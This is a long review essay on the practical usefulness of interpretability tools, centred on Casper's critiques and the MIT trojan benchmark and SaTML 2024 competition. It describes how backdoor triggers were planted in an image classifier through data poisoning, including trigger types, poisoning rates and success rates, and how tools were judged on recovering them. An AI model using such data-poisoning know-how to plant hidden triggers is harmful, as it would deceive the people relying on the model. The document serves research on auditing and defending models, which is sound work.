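Casper thought none of the four papers had tested interpretability in a way an engineer would find convincing. He added that they weren't necessarily bad, and that Arenas and colleagues had only intended to do theoretical work.

Four papers are too few to support a strong conclusion. If half of all interpretability papers included a practical test, four drawn at random would all lack one with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If a quarter did, the probability would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The check is therefore fair evidence that most papers lacked practical tests, but very weak evidence that almost all did. The sample also wasn't random, since searching for one word in the title misses papers on "explanations", "saliency" or "circuits".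 The only person judging the papers was a critic who already had a view.

### Hand-picked pictures

Casper looked more closely at a line of mechanistic research that began with Chris Olah and colleagues in the online journal *Distill*. He argued that the researchers picked their best results, studied toy tasks, depended on a lot of expert labour, and hadn't produced anything engineers would choose to use. He didn't think every criticism applied to every paper. Olah and Nanda both commented on the post, and Nanda corrected a mistake in an earlier draft.

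Casper criticised two *Distill* articles for cherry-picking. The first, from 2017, introduced a popular form of feature visualisation and opened with very clear images. Casper set these beside some typical visualisations from a public library, which were much murkier. His comparison was informal too, and the murky images came from a different network. The second article, from 2020, described circuits, including one for detecting curves. A large network contains a vast number of possible groups of neurons, so someone who looks through enough of them will find a few that seem to have a neat explanation. Casper objected that Olah and colleagues had not allowed for this, although they had acknowledged that explanations reached in this way sometimes fail to generalise.

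He also complained that the 2017 article checked its visualisations against ordinary photographs that activated the same neuron. He asked why researchers shouldn't just use the photographs, if they were good enough to confirm what the neuron responded to.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues had already tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people a set of reference images for one unit of an image classifier, then two new photographs, and asked which of the two would excite the unit strongly. With no reference images, people did little better than the 50% expected by chance. With synthetic images made by Olah and colleagues' method, they were right 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs that excited the unit, included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time. They were also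 more confident and, when they answered correctly, nearly four seconds faster. The first experiment had only 10 participants, but a second with 23 gave the same result, and experts did no better than lay people.

The baseline shows that an accuracy of 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because a search through existing photographs does better. The experiment gives less support to the charge of cherry-picking. Borowski and colleagues also compared units hand-picked for their clear visualisations with units chosen at random, and found no significant difference in how well people did. At least for this task, the missing baseline was a bigger problem than the choice of examples.

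A commenter defended feature visualisation by citing a part of the 2017 article where several neurons responded to similar photographs, but the synthetic images seemed to show which aspect of the photographs each one responded to. Casper agreed that photographs and synthetic images could complement each other, but still wanted a test on a task. The experiment also favours photographs, because people had to make predictions about other photographs. A collection of existing pictures can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of them, such as the emoji in the "bullfrog" trojan.

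### Interpretability illusions

Photographs and sentences taken from a dataset can also mislead people because the pattern they suggest may depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. They looked at the ten sentences from each of several large collections that activated a neuron most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one collection would have been confident in an account of the neuron that was wrong or at best badly incomplete.

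Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators looked for shared themes in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set held a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both found a theme for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 different themes across four collections of text. The researchers also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons, and both annotators found themes for 27 of 33, about the same rate as for individual neurons.

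Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences internally. Sentences from the same collection lie close together, as do sentences on similar subjects. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and share a theme, whether or not the model uses that direction for anything. The team did find evidence that some directions kept their meaning across collections, so researchers should test a label on several kinds of data before believing it.

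Other researchers have since argued over what counts as an illusion. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues applied the term to a more careful kind of method, in which researchers replace part of a model's activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this definition would class even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. Wu, Geiger and colleagues still thought the examples had helped the field. The dispute is about experiments that intervene on the model, so it doesn't justify labels based on top examples alone.

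In their 2025 review of open problems, Sharkey and colleagues repeated the broader complaint that researchers mistake hypotheses for conclusions. Nanda and others whose work Casper had criticised were among the co-authors.

### Toy tasks

Casper took his examples of toy tasks from some of the most admired papers in the field. Cammarata and colleagues had explained that an image classifier detects curves by finding edges in the pixels and assembling them into curves, which is an unsurprising method. Two papers from Anthropic dealt with induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text. The researchers studied these directly in small models, but relied mostly on correlations and analogy for large ones, and called some of their own evidence weak. Nanda and colleagues had worked out how a tiny network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face.

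The most interesting case is a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, because it used GPT-2 Small, which was a real language model. The researchers wanted to know how it completes a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping together and John then hands some milk to somebody. They found a circuit that seemed to follow a simple procedure:

1. Collect the names that have appeared so far: Mary, John, John.
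2. Discard any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the name that is left: Mary.

Casper tried a harder sentence, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives a gift of roller skates to someone the model has to name. Bob and Charlie have both appeared twice, so the procedure gives "Alice", but GPT-2 Small correctly answered "Charlie". The model must therefore have another way of working out who receives a gift, which the circuit doesn't explain. The paper accounted for the model's behaviour only on sentences with one particular structure.

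Casper also argued that a circuit which does a task in isolation may not be doing that task inside the full network. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that one can take a network with random weights, delete those that hurt performance on a task, and get a subnetwork that does the task. Doing this doesn't reveal a mechanism in the original network. Wang and colleagues had partly guarded against this problem by switching their circuit off, which harmed the model's performance but didn't destroy it.

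Casper thought that all of the papers made fairly compelling cases, and that the work on curves and modular addition left little room for doubt. But he complained that none of them explained how the researchers had chosen the task, so a reader couldn't tell how many other tasks they might have tried first. Writing as scasper, he raised the same question with someone who had studied how a language model chooses between "a" and "an". He said the task looked convenient, and like something that could result from p-hacking, or running many analyses and reporting the one that worked. The first reply evidently didn't satisfy him, because he asked again why they had picked this task and not some other simple one.

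When a commenter defended toy problems, Casper replied that he had seen no clear trend towards competitive engineering in six years of research on circuits. The criticism that researchers choose convenient cases to study has held up well. Sharkey and colleagues discuss "streetlight interpretability", among other problems, in a paper published in a machine learning journal in September 2025.

### From expert labour to automated explanations

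Researchers used toy tasks partly because they relied on experts to form and test every hypothesis by hand. Casper compared forming a hypothesis to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description or examples of what it should do. Program synthesis is hard, and in 2023 it still failed on large problems. He concluded that mechanistic interpretability could only scale up if researchers automated hypothesis generation, and that work on this automation was the only kind of mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritise.

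One commenter thought full automation was too high a bar. People are good at some parts of the job, so the important measure is how quickly human labour grows as networks get bigger. Ideally, it would stay constant or grow with the logarithm of the network's size. With logarithmic growth, making a network a thousand times larger would add only a fixed amount of work. This is a better target than Casper's because it allows a tool to be useful long before it can work without people.

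Automation has since advanced considerably. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits that human researchers had already found and explained. For each component, the agent looked at initial results, proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, and repeated this until it settled on a description. It used an average of 14 experiments or other tool calls per component. A second language model then judged whether the descriptions matched the experts' published ones. Across six tasks, including the one with Mary and John, the agent was competitive with the experts but didn't consistently match them.

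Haklay and colleagues distrusted their own result. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single step, did about as well, so letting the agent design experiments had brought no consistent benefit. Claude also showed signs of having memorised the published answer to at least one task, and could guess other answers from superficial clues.

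Some of the experts' answers were doubtful too. Earlier researchers had labelled one component of a small language model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the preceding token (a word or piece of a word). When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the preceding token received most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that gave this component a different label would have lost marks. As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers and checks whether components that supposedly share a function are interchangeable inside the model.

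So the criticism about expert labour is much weaker than it was in 2023. A language model can now produce hypotheses that used to take an expert many hours, at least once someone has identified the circuit, and researchers have made progress on automating that step too. It is still hard to know whether a hypothesis is right. Agreement with an expert is poor evidence if the expert's label was only a plausible guess, and automation will produce far more plausible guesses. The tasks have changed less than the tools. The six circuits came from models with at most seven billion weights, and from problems such as completing an acronym or tracking which box contains the apple.

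### Old ideas under new names

Casper thought safety researchers had made their work harder by ignoring people outside their own circle. Methods already existed for turning networks into decision trees or short programs, and he believed some of these had come closer to the mechanistic researchers' goals than those researchers had. In the 2022 survey, only one of the 21 subsections on methods was about circuits, and only four drew heavily on work by the AI safety community.

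Casper's main example was superposition. Since at least 2012, machine learning researchers had studied "entanglement", in which a network mixes several concepts across the same neurons, and had developed ways to "disentangle" them so that each neuron tends to match one concept. In *Distill* articles from 2017 and 2020, Olah and colleagues described neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and the safety community came to call the problem "polysemanticity" and "superposition". A 2016 paper on word meanings had already used similar terms. Casper said that the two *Distill* articles hardly engaged with the older research, although a later Anthropic paper covered it much more thoroughly. The safety community also presented a new kind of unit that makes neurons in a layer compete with each other, with little discussion of earlier versions of the idea, such as the one used in AlexNet,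 the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom.

Readers disagreed about whether this was a problem. One argued that reframing an old idea can be productive because nobody sees all the consequences of what they already know, and because working something out afresh teaches people how to work things out. Another said that groups often study the same thing under different names and that their different perspectives can help. This reader asked Casper for an older paper that had made the same points with much the same experiments. Casper agreed that reframing is sometimes productive but saw no such benefit in this case. He said that the different terms had confused him, and that research on disentanglement had produced useful methods for building more interpretable networks while the safety community had not.

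Casper showed that the safety community had neglected relevant work, but he didn't show that it had wasted years repeating that work, since he didn't identify a duplicated experiment. The community could have learned from the older research. For example, Räuker and colleagues mention a proof that no method can disentangle concepts without supervision unless it builds in assumptions about the model and the data. Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features are active at once, and anyone who knows the proof has reason to ask whether that assumption is true.

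Research communities outside AI safety were also insular. Hase and Shen had noticed that papers from computer vision, language and general machine learning conferences formed three clusters that mostly didn't cite each other, and they too complained that researchers were redoing existing work.

### Nothing that engineers would choose

Casper's last criticism applied to the whole line of research. He noted that Wang and colleagues had come closest to a competitive test when they switched off their circuit. At the other extreme, a 2022 Anthropic paper claimed to have made a network more interpretable because people who looked at the inputs exciting each neuron found it easier to come up with a hypothesis about what the neuron did. That seems weak evidence, given the example of neuron 221.

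He then asked readers to imagine hearing that circuits researchers had repurposed an image generator by reverse-engineering it, switched off the neurons behind a bias, or discovered hundreds of ways to fool a classifier by pasting one picture into another. Many people would be impressed, but researchers had already done similar things with other methods.

The published papers support well the charge that mechanistic researchers hadn't shown their tools to be competitive, but they can't establish the further charge that the tools weren't competitive, because hardly anyone has run the comparison. Casper seems to have recognised the difference, since he said that current approaches "may" be ill-equipped for practical problems and urged the same researchers to try debugging models or planting backdoors in them.

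Comparisons have become more common since, but Sharkey and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers seldom tested their methods against fair baselines. That year Potts, a defender of the field, advised researchers to analyse problems that people care about and "book some more concrete wins" in improving models. When Casper made his criticisms, he and his colleagues had already begun a comparison of their own, using image classifiers with planted trojans.

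## Experiments with planted bugs in image classifiers

The experiments compared how well interpretability tools help people find trojans (planted bugs) in an image classifier. *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, by Casper, Li and colleagues, described a first version in February 2023. The finished study appeared at NeurIPS that year as *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. The study applied the first of Casper's three tests of usefulness, predicting what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs.

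### How the researchers planted the trojans

Casper and colleagues had planted a smiley-face emoji as a trigger for "bullfrog", so they knew what an interpretability tool should find for that class. They could also paste the emoji into any picture and see the classifier's answer change, which confirmed that the emoji was the cause.

The test has only one right answer for each trojan and doesn't give a full account of the network. A tool might find another real association with "bullfrog", and the test would count that as a failure.

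The researchers started with ResNet-50, a widely used classifier that had already learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They trained it for two more passes through a poisoned copy of the data, choosing the wrong answers at random from the 1,000 classes. The trojans were of three types:

- Patch trojans. The researchers pasted a small picture, such as the emoji, onto one training image in 3,000 and changed the label. They varied its colours and blurred its edges, so that the network couldn't simply learn to react to a sharp-edged square.
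- Style trojans. They repainted one image in 3,000 in the colours and textures of another picture, so that a piggy bank might seem to be made of jellybeans, and changed the label.
- Natural feature trojans. For these, such as the fork trojan, they changed only the labels.

Half of the patch and style trojans worked only on one class of picture. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an "orangutan", but was supposed to have no effect on pictures of anything else. To train the network to make this distinction, the researchers also pasted the star onto pictures of other things and left those labels correct.

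| Trigger | Type | Works on | Wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any picture | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any picture | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any picture | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any picture | Ice cream | 100% |
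| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any picture | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any picture | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any picture | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any picture | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The patch and style trojans worked 82% to 100% of the time, but the natural feature trojans worked only 31% to 43% of the time, probably because forks in real photographs vary much more than copies of one emoji.

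### Saliency maps against an edge detector

The researchers first tested 16 saliency methods from Captum, a public software library. Ten of these calculate how sensitive the network's answer is to each pixel, and six change parts of the picture and measure how the answer changes. The test used only patch trojans, because the researchers knew exactly which pixels the patch covered. They measured the correlation between each method's map and the patch's true location in 100 pictures, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They used the edge detector as the baseline.

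Of the 16 methods, only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five others did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The methods that change the picture did best, with five of the six beating the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten that rely on pixel sensitivity. The researchers ran the same test on a second classifier, VGG19.

Occlusion, also one of the simplest methods, covers part of the picture, measures how much the network's answer changes, then moves the cover and repeats. It can probably detect a small square patch easily. Casper and colleagues point out that it tends to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and groups of features that work together.

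The other methods' results depended on the measure used. The first version of the study used the average error per pixel instead of correlation. On that measure, most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but most also did worse than a blank map. A 64 × 64 pixel patch covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 picture, so a blank map has an average error of about 0.08. A map that marked the patch perfectly but gave every other pixel a value of 0.1 would have a higher error, about 0.09. Casper and colleagues accepted that a map could do worse than a blank one and still be informative. Occlusion came out best on both measures, so that result is fairly solid.

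Saliency methods require an image that already contains the trigger, so most of the study tested tools that construct a trigger from the network alone.

### Fooling a network to learn about it

Several of those tools came from research on adversarial attacks. In 2017 Brown and colleagues developed the adversarial patch, a small square whose pixels a computer adjusts until the network gives a chosen wrong answer wherever the square appears in an image. These patches mostly look like odd textures to people, so they reveal little except that the network can be fooled.

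In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) wanted patches that people could describe. Their method adjusts the internal numbers that an image generator, a type of network, turns into a realistic picture, instead of adjusting the pixels directly. Since the generator has learned what objects look like, the patches tend to contain recognisable shapes and colours.

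When they used this method to make a classifier mistake bees for flies, the patches showed coloured circles. This suggested that the network would mistake a bee for a fly if there were colourful balls nearby. But a computer-made patch can also contain patterns that people don't notice, and these might have fooled the network instead. So the researchers looked for a real object with coloured circles and pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network had been 55% confident that the picture showed a bee, but after this change it was 97% confident that it showed a fly.

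They called this a copy/paste attack. It lets anyone use two photographs to test what a picture only suggests about a network. In his interview with Casper, Filan compared this kind of understanding with a result from the board game Go. Researchers had trained a program to beat the best Go-playing AIs, though a beginner could beat the program after a day or two of lessons. A decent human player could watch the program's trick and copy it, which suggests that the player had learned something real about the Go-playing AIs' weakness.

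The bee is a good demonstration but no more than that, because the researchers picked out the shapes by eye, allowed themselves up to ten photographs for most attacks, and showed only the six pictures out of 50 on which each attack worked best. They called their evaluation a proof of concept and said they were already developing a benchmark with planted trojans.

A year later, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the human from the search. Their method is called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), and it works like this:

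1. Create ten synthetic patches that make the network mistake one class for another, such as an envelope for a carton.
2. Run these patches and about 265,000 ordinary images through the network, and record its activations near the final layer.
3. Pick the 300 ordinary images whose activations are most similar to those of the synthetic patches, leaving out any that the network thinks might show a carton.
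4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 pictures of envelopes, and keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in "carton" the most.

The search also found faults that nobody had planted. For envelopes and cartons, it returned pictures of cats. The researchers attributed this to a bias in the training data, presumably because people like to photograph cats in boxes. Other faults had less to do with the data. The network treated black and white birds as evidence of a killer whale, and red or orange cars as evidence of a fiddler crab.

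SNAFUE reproduced all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, which gave 50,000 pasted images that did not depict the target class. Of these, 6.9% fooled the network at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of pieces cut from pictures of the target class itself.

SNAFUE did much worse on classes that have little in common. The researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic objects, because a car that fails to notice a pedestrian is dangerous. Only one of 1,000 images caused this mistake at least half the time. SNAFUE can also find only images that are in its collection, and it sometimes misses those. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE returned the right one in its top ten in only two of four cases.

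The 2023 study included SNAFUE and another new method, RFLA-Gen. RFLA-Gen is a version of the 2021 technique robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA), which makes one patch at a time. The new version retrains the generator so that it can quickly produce any number of different patches for the same attack.

### Nine tools and a thousand people

Besides SNAFUE and the two RFLA methods, the researchers tested adversarial patches, a security tool called TABOR that reconstructs triggers, and four versions of feature visualisation. Two versions searched for images that strongly activate the output neuron for the wrong answer, such as "bullfrog". The other two did the same for ten neurons inside the network that strongly affect that output. In each pair, one version built the image from overlapping waves (Fourier) and the other used a small neural network to draw it (CPPN).

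The researchers used each tool to produce 100 images per trojan and kept the ten that scored best on that tool's objective. For each tool, 100 people looked at these ten images and chose the trigger from eight options. The researchers made the choice moderately difficult by including options with similar colours or meanings. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. Nobody took more than one survey, so 1,000 people took part in all.

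The table gives the share of correct answers. The last column is the average Casper and colleagues reported, and each of the other columns is the average of their results for the four trojans of one type.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| RFLA | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
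| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron (CPPN) | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons (CPPN) | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron (Fourier) | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons (Fourier) | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
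| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The best score, 49%, includes some lucky guesses. Suppose that people recognise the trigger with probability k and otherwise pick one of the eight options at random. Then

0.49 = k + (1 − k) × 0.125

k = (0.49 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.42

So even when people saw every tool's images, they really recognised the trigger only about 42% of the time. This figure is rough because people who couldn't recognise the trigger didn't choose evenly among the options. For some trojans, almost nobody chose the right answer, so the images must have led people towards a wrong one. By contrast, TABOR's images looked much like random noise, but 47% of people correctly chose the strawberry. Casper and colleagues suspected that in some cases the noise happened to look more like the right option than the others.

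The average of 49% also combines very different results for different kinds of trojan. People who saw all the tools' images identified 81% of natural features and 58% of patches, but only 8% of styles, which is worse than guessing. Without the style trojans, their average would have been about 70%. The result for natural features is the most encouraging, since these trojans had the weakest effect on the network and are probably the most similar to real faults.

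No single tool was reliable for every bug. When shown RFLA's images, 98% of people identified the fork, but only 1% did when shown images from RFLA-Gen, a closely related method. Feature visualisation of the output neuron was the best tool for the smiley emoji, which 97% of people identified, but only 1% identified the strawberry with it. Casper and colleagues concluded that engineers need several tools and shouldn't look for one perfect method.

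This advice is reasonable, but the study gives it only weak support. People who saw images from all nine tools did only two percentage points better than those who saw RFLA's alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. For the emoji, they scored 70%, compared with 97% for the best single tool. If people had known which tool to trust for each trojan, they would have averaged about 72%, although this figure is inflated by picking out the luckiest results. Much of the difficulty seems to be deciding which images to believe, and adding more tools doesn't solve that problem.

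The results for inner neurons are relevant to mechanistic interpretability. With one way of building images, looking at neurons inside the network worked less well than looking at the output neuron, and with the other it worked no better. Casper and colleagues thought that networks probably recognise a trigger through several neurons at once, and that many of the neurons they examined had little to do with the trojan. The test covers only one simple way of choosing and viewing neurons, so it isn't evidence against circuits research as a whole, but it does suggest that someone looking for an unknown bug can waste a lot of time on individual neurons.

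All three of the best single tools came from the MIT group, which had also designed the test. The group has criticized researchers for choosing measures that favor their own methods, and the same criticism could apply here, although the group made its materials public and offered money to anyone who could do better.

A bigger problem is that the study compared the tools only with each other and with guessing. This is fair for an emoji or a strange style, since ordinary photographs don't contain them. But some do contain forks, and the network labelled about three in ten of those "cicada". An engineer could have collected the test pictures that the network wrongly called "cicada" and looked for something they had in common. This method, which is similar to Bob's in Casper's gorilla parable, might well have revealed the fork. The study shows that some synthesis tools are much better than others,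 but it doesn't show that they beat this simpler method on the natural features, where they did best.

The researchers also tried to replace the people with CLIP, a model that matches images with words. It did much worse, averaging between 6% and 21% depending on the tool, so using the benchmark properly still meant paying for surveys.

### The 2024 competition

The group then invited other researchers to beat its results in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page offered $4,000 for the best score above 49% on the 12 known trojans. The same network contained four secret natural feature trojans, and entrants could win up to $1,000 for naming each trigger. They knew the wrong answers these triggers caused, such as "drum", and had one guess per trojan. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*,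 Casper had said entrants could use any method, mechanistic or not.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), co-written with the entrants, reports the results. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is the type of image classifier the group used. Yun and colleagues won and set a new record with a modified version of RFLA-Gen. Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University came second with FEUD, which makes a rough version of the trigger, uses one model to describe it in words, and uses another to redraw it from the description.

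Angus Nicolson of the University of Oxford came third with TextCAVs, which produces words instead of pictures. It translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the classifier's activations and measures how much moving them in that direction would raise the classifier's score for "drum". Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs came fourth with Prototype Generation, which adjusts pixels directly and assumes very little about what the result should look like. A fifth entrant, Hieu Minh Nguyen of Apart Research, tried to find the secret trojans with SNAFUE.

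| Entrant | Method | Known trojans | Secret trojans found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | RFLA-Gen2 | 1st, new record | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | FEUD | 2nd | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | TextCAVs | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Prototype Generation | 4th | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen | SNAFUE | – | 1 of 4 |

The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. They were weak, with success rates from 18% for the chair to 40% for the plant. The five entrants still got 15 of their 20 guesses right, without a list of options to choose from. This is probably the project's best evidence that interpretability tools can find a fault nobody has described. But the entrants were experts working on their own methods, and the organisers listed only those who had found at least one trojan.

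SNAFUE's wrong guesses show how a search for a trojan can turn up ordinary associations instead. For the trojan that caused the answer "punching bag", Nguyen guessed boxing gloves, which often appear with punching bags and may be a sensible thing for the network to associate with them. For "drum", Nguyen guessed a barrel, which looks like a drum. Tagade and Rumbelow had a similar difficulty, and found that what the network had properly learned about a class tended to obscure the trojan.

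The two entries that found all four secret trojans compared the poisoned network with a clean one. TextCAVs ranks words by how much more sensitive the poisoned network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet classifier is. RFLA-Gen2 also uses differences between the two networks' outputs. An engineer who has adapted a public model could likewise compare it with the original. But if a network picks up a fault during its original training, no clean copy exists.

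Nobody solved the style trojans. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* had described these as the hardest and said that methods suited to them would be especially useful. The captions that Moore and Shriver published for FEUD named the clownfish, green star, fork and donut triggers, and the smiley emoji caption was "there is a yellow object with a face on it". But for two style trojans, the captions described something else: a plate of food with a banana for elephant skin, and birds on a branch for wood grain.

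A style affects the whole picture, while most of these tools try to produce an object. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools can't interpret styles, or that ordinary people can't recognise this kind of trigger from a tool's output, or both. Across the 2023 study and the competition, several methods helped people find all the patch and natural feature triggers. The researchers took this as encouraging evidence that tools for image models may be a practical and competitive way to find combinations of real objects that make a model fail.

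### Limits of the benchmark

Trojans tend to be strong associations, so Casper and colleagues accept that real debugging may be much harder than finding planted bugs. But difficulty doesn't depend on strength alone. The weakest trojans in the study were the easiest to find, while the style trojans were strong but very hard to find. SNAFUE also found hundreds of faults in a network that nobody had tampered with. The researchers still needed planted bugs because nobody has a full list of a network's natural faults to check what the tool missed.

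The people in the surveys also had more help than an engineer would. The right answer was always among the eight options, so an image only had to look more like a strawberry than like seven other things. The tools were also given the wrong answer that the trojan caused, and sometimes the class of picture it worked on. An engineer with a new network would have 1,000 classes to check, and the tools would produce images for all of them, even though most would have no trojan. The surveys included no classes without a trojan, so they can't be used to estimate how often a tool would raise a false alarm. A false alarm is easy to check when the suspected trigger is an object such as a banana, since the engineer can paste one into some pictures and see how the network classifies them.

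All of the triggers were things that people can see and name, but networks also rely on patterns that people can't recognise. Casper described a 2019 experiment to Filan in which researchers made tiny changes to pictures so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. Almost all the labels looked wrong to a person. But a new network trained on these pictures did meaningfully well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the tiny changes must have contained real information about the classes. A fault that depends on such patterns could escape any tool whose output a person has to recognise.

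The study is also small, with 12 trojans in one network, and its results may depend on details of the surveys. Casper and colleagues didn't think a poor score was strong evidence that a tool had no value. In the competition report, they described trojan tests as a basic sanity check.

Nobody seems to have repeated the human test on a newer image model. The nearest work uses planted triggers for other purposes:

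- *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies trojans in a newer type of image model. Its researchers used their knowledge of the trigger to find the direction in the model's activations that represents it, and then used that direction to remove the trojan. This is closer to Casper's second test, changing the network, than to the discovery of an unknown bug.
- *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests saliency methods on planted triggers, as the MIT group did, but includes invisible ones.
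- *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports on a later SaTML competition, in which entrants had to identify triggers hidden in models that forecast how measurements change over time.

Casper and colleagues wanted researchers to apply similar tests to language models. The methods don't transfer easily because they rely on small adjustments to an image, such as making a pixel slightly redder, and words can't be changed gradually. SaTML 2024 held a separate competition on trojans in language models, and other groups have since planted more complicated hidden behaviours in these models.

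## Two challenges to recover a secret rule from a trained network

In February 2023 Casper also set two challenges, for which he trained two small networks on labels produced by secret rules. Others had to study each network to work out its rule and how the network carried it out. This required more than the trojan experiments, in which people searched a network for individual faults. The challenges relate to his third test of usefulness, which is replacing a network with a simpler program that does the same job.

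Casper had accused mechanistic researchers of choosing convenient tasks, so he chose the tasks for these challenges himself. As far as he knew, solving one would be the first time AI safety researchers had mechanistically explained how a network solved a task they hadn't picked. He also chose rules that the networks learned only imperfectly, because the models engineers work with rarely learn an elegant solution. These were still toy problems, but he thought a method that failed on them was unlikely to do much for safety.

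Solvers could use any tool, and could even find the rule by other means first, but they had to explain the network's mechanism and give evidence. Casper would judge the entries, possibly with Nanda, and the two put up $1,500 for charity. The researchers Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles within months, though their solution to the second came with a reservation. Each took them about 24 working hours, plus a few more days for testing. Casper had expected the puzzles to last longer, and several others had told him they were stuck.

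### The image network

The first network sorted MNIST's handwritten digits into two classes, 0 and 1, which had nothing to do with which digit was shown. It matched the secret labels on 95.58% of test images. Casper said the rule could be stated in one sentence and gave an image of a handwritten 1 as a hint.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started with the 200 neurons just before the output. They used a standard statistical method to reduce each image's 200 activations to a point on a two-dimensional plot, and the points formed a V. Images the network labelled 0 were near the corner of the V, and images it labelled 1 were along the two arms.

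They then ran feature visualisation on all 200 neurons. Some of the pictures looked like a 1 and others like a 1 in negative, so they added the hint image to the plot, where it landed at the far end of one arm. The image furthest along the other arm was a zero, which didn't help, but a negative of the hint image lined up with that arm perfectly. They concluded that 48 neurons detected the hint image, 31 "anti-detectors" responded to its negative, and the other 121 did nothing. The network answered 1 if either group responded strongly enough, and 0 otherwise.

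Casper's rule measured how far each image was from the hint image by adding up the differences between their pixels. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's version looked different. They subtracted ½ from each pixel of the hint image, multiplied the result by the matching pixel of the new image, and added up the products. The two measures are nearly equivalent. Let x be a pixel of the new image and t the matching pixel of the hint image, with 0 for black and 1 for white. If t is purely black or white, then

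|x − t| = t − 2x(t − ½)

So a higher score means a smaller distance, and the match is inexact only because of grey pixels in the hint image. Their formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

### Causal scrubbing

To test what the pictures suggested the neurons did, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first set the neurons' activations to zero. Doing this to the anti-detectors didn't turn them off and pushed almost every image into class 1. Setting each neuron to its lowest observed value worked much better. Without the anti-detectors, the network did no better than chance on images that resembled the negative but was barely affected on those that resembled the hint image. Removing the detectors had the opposite effect.

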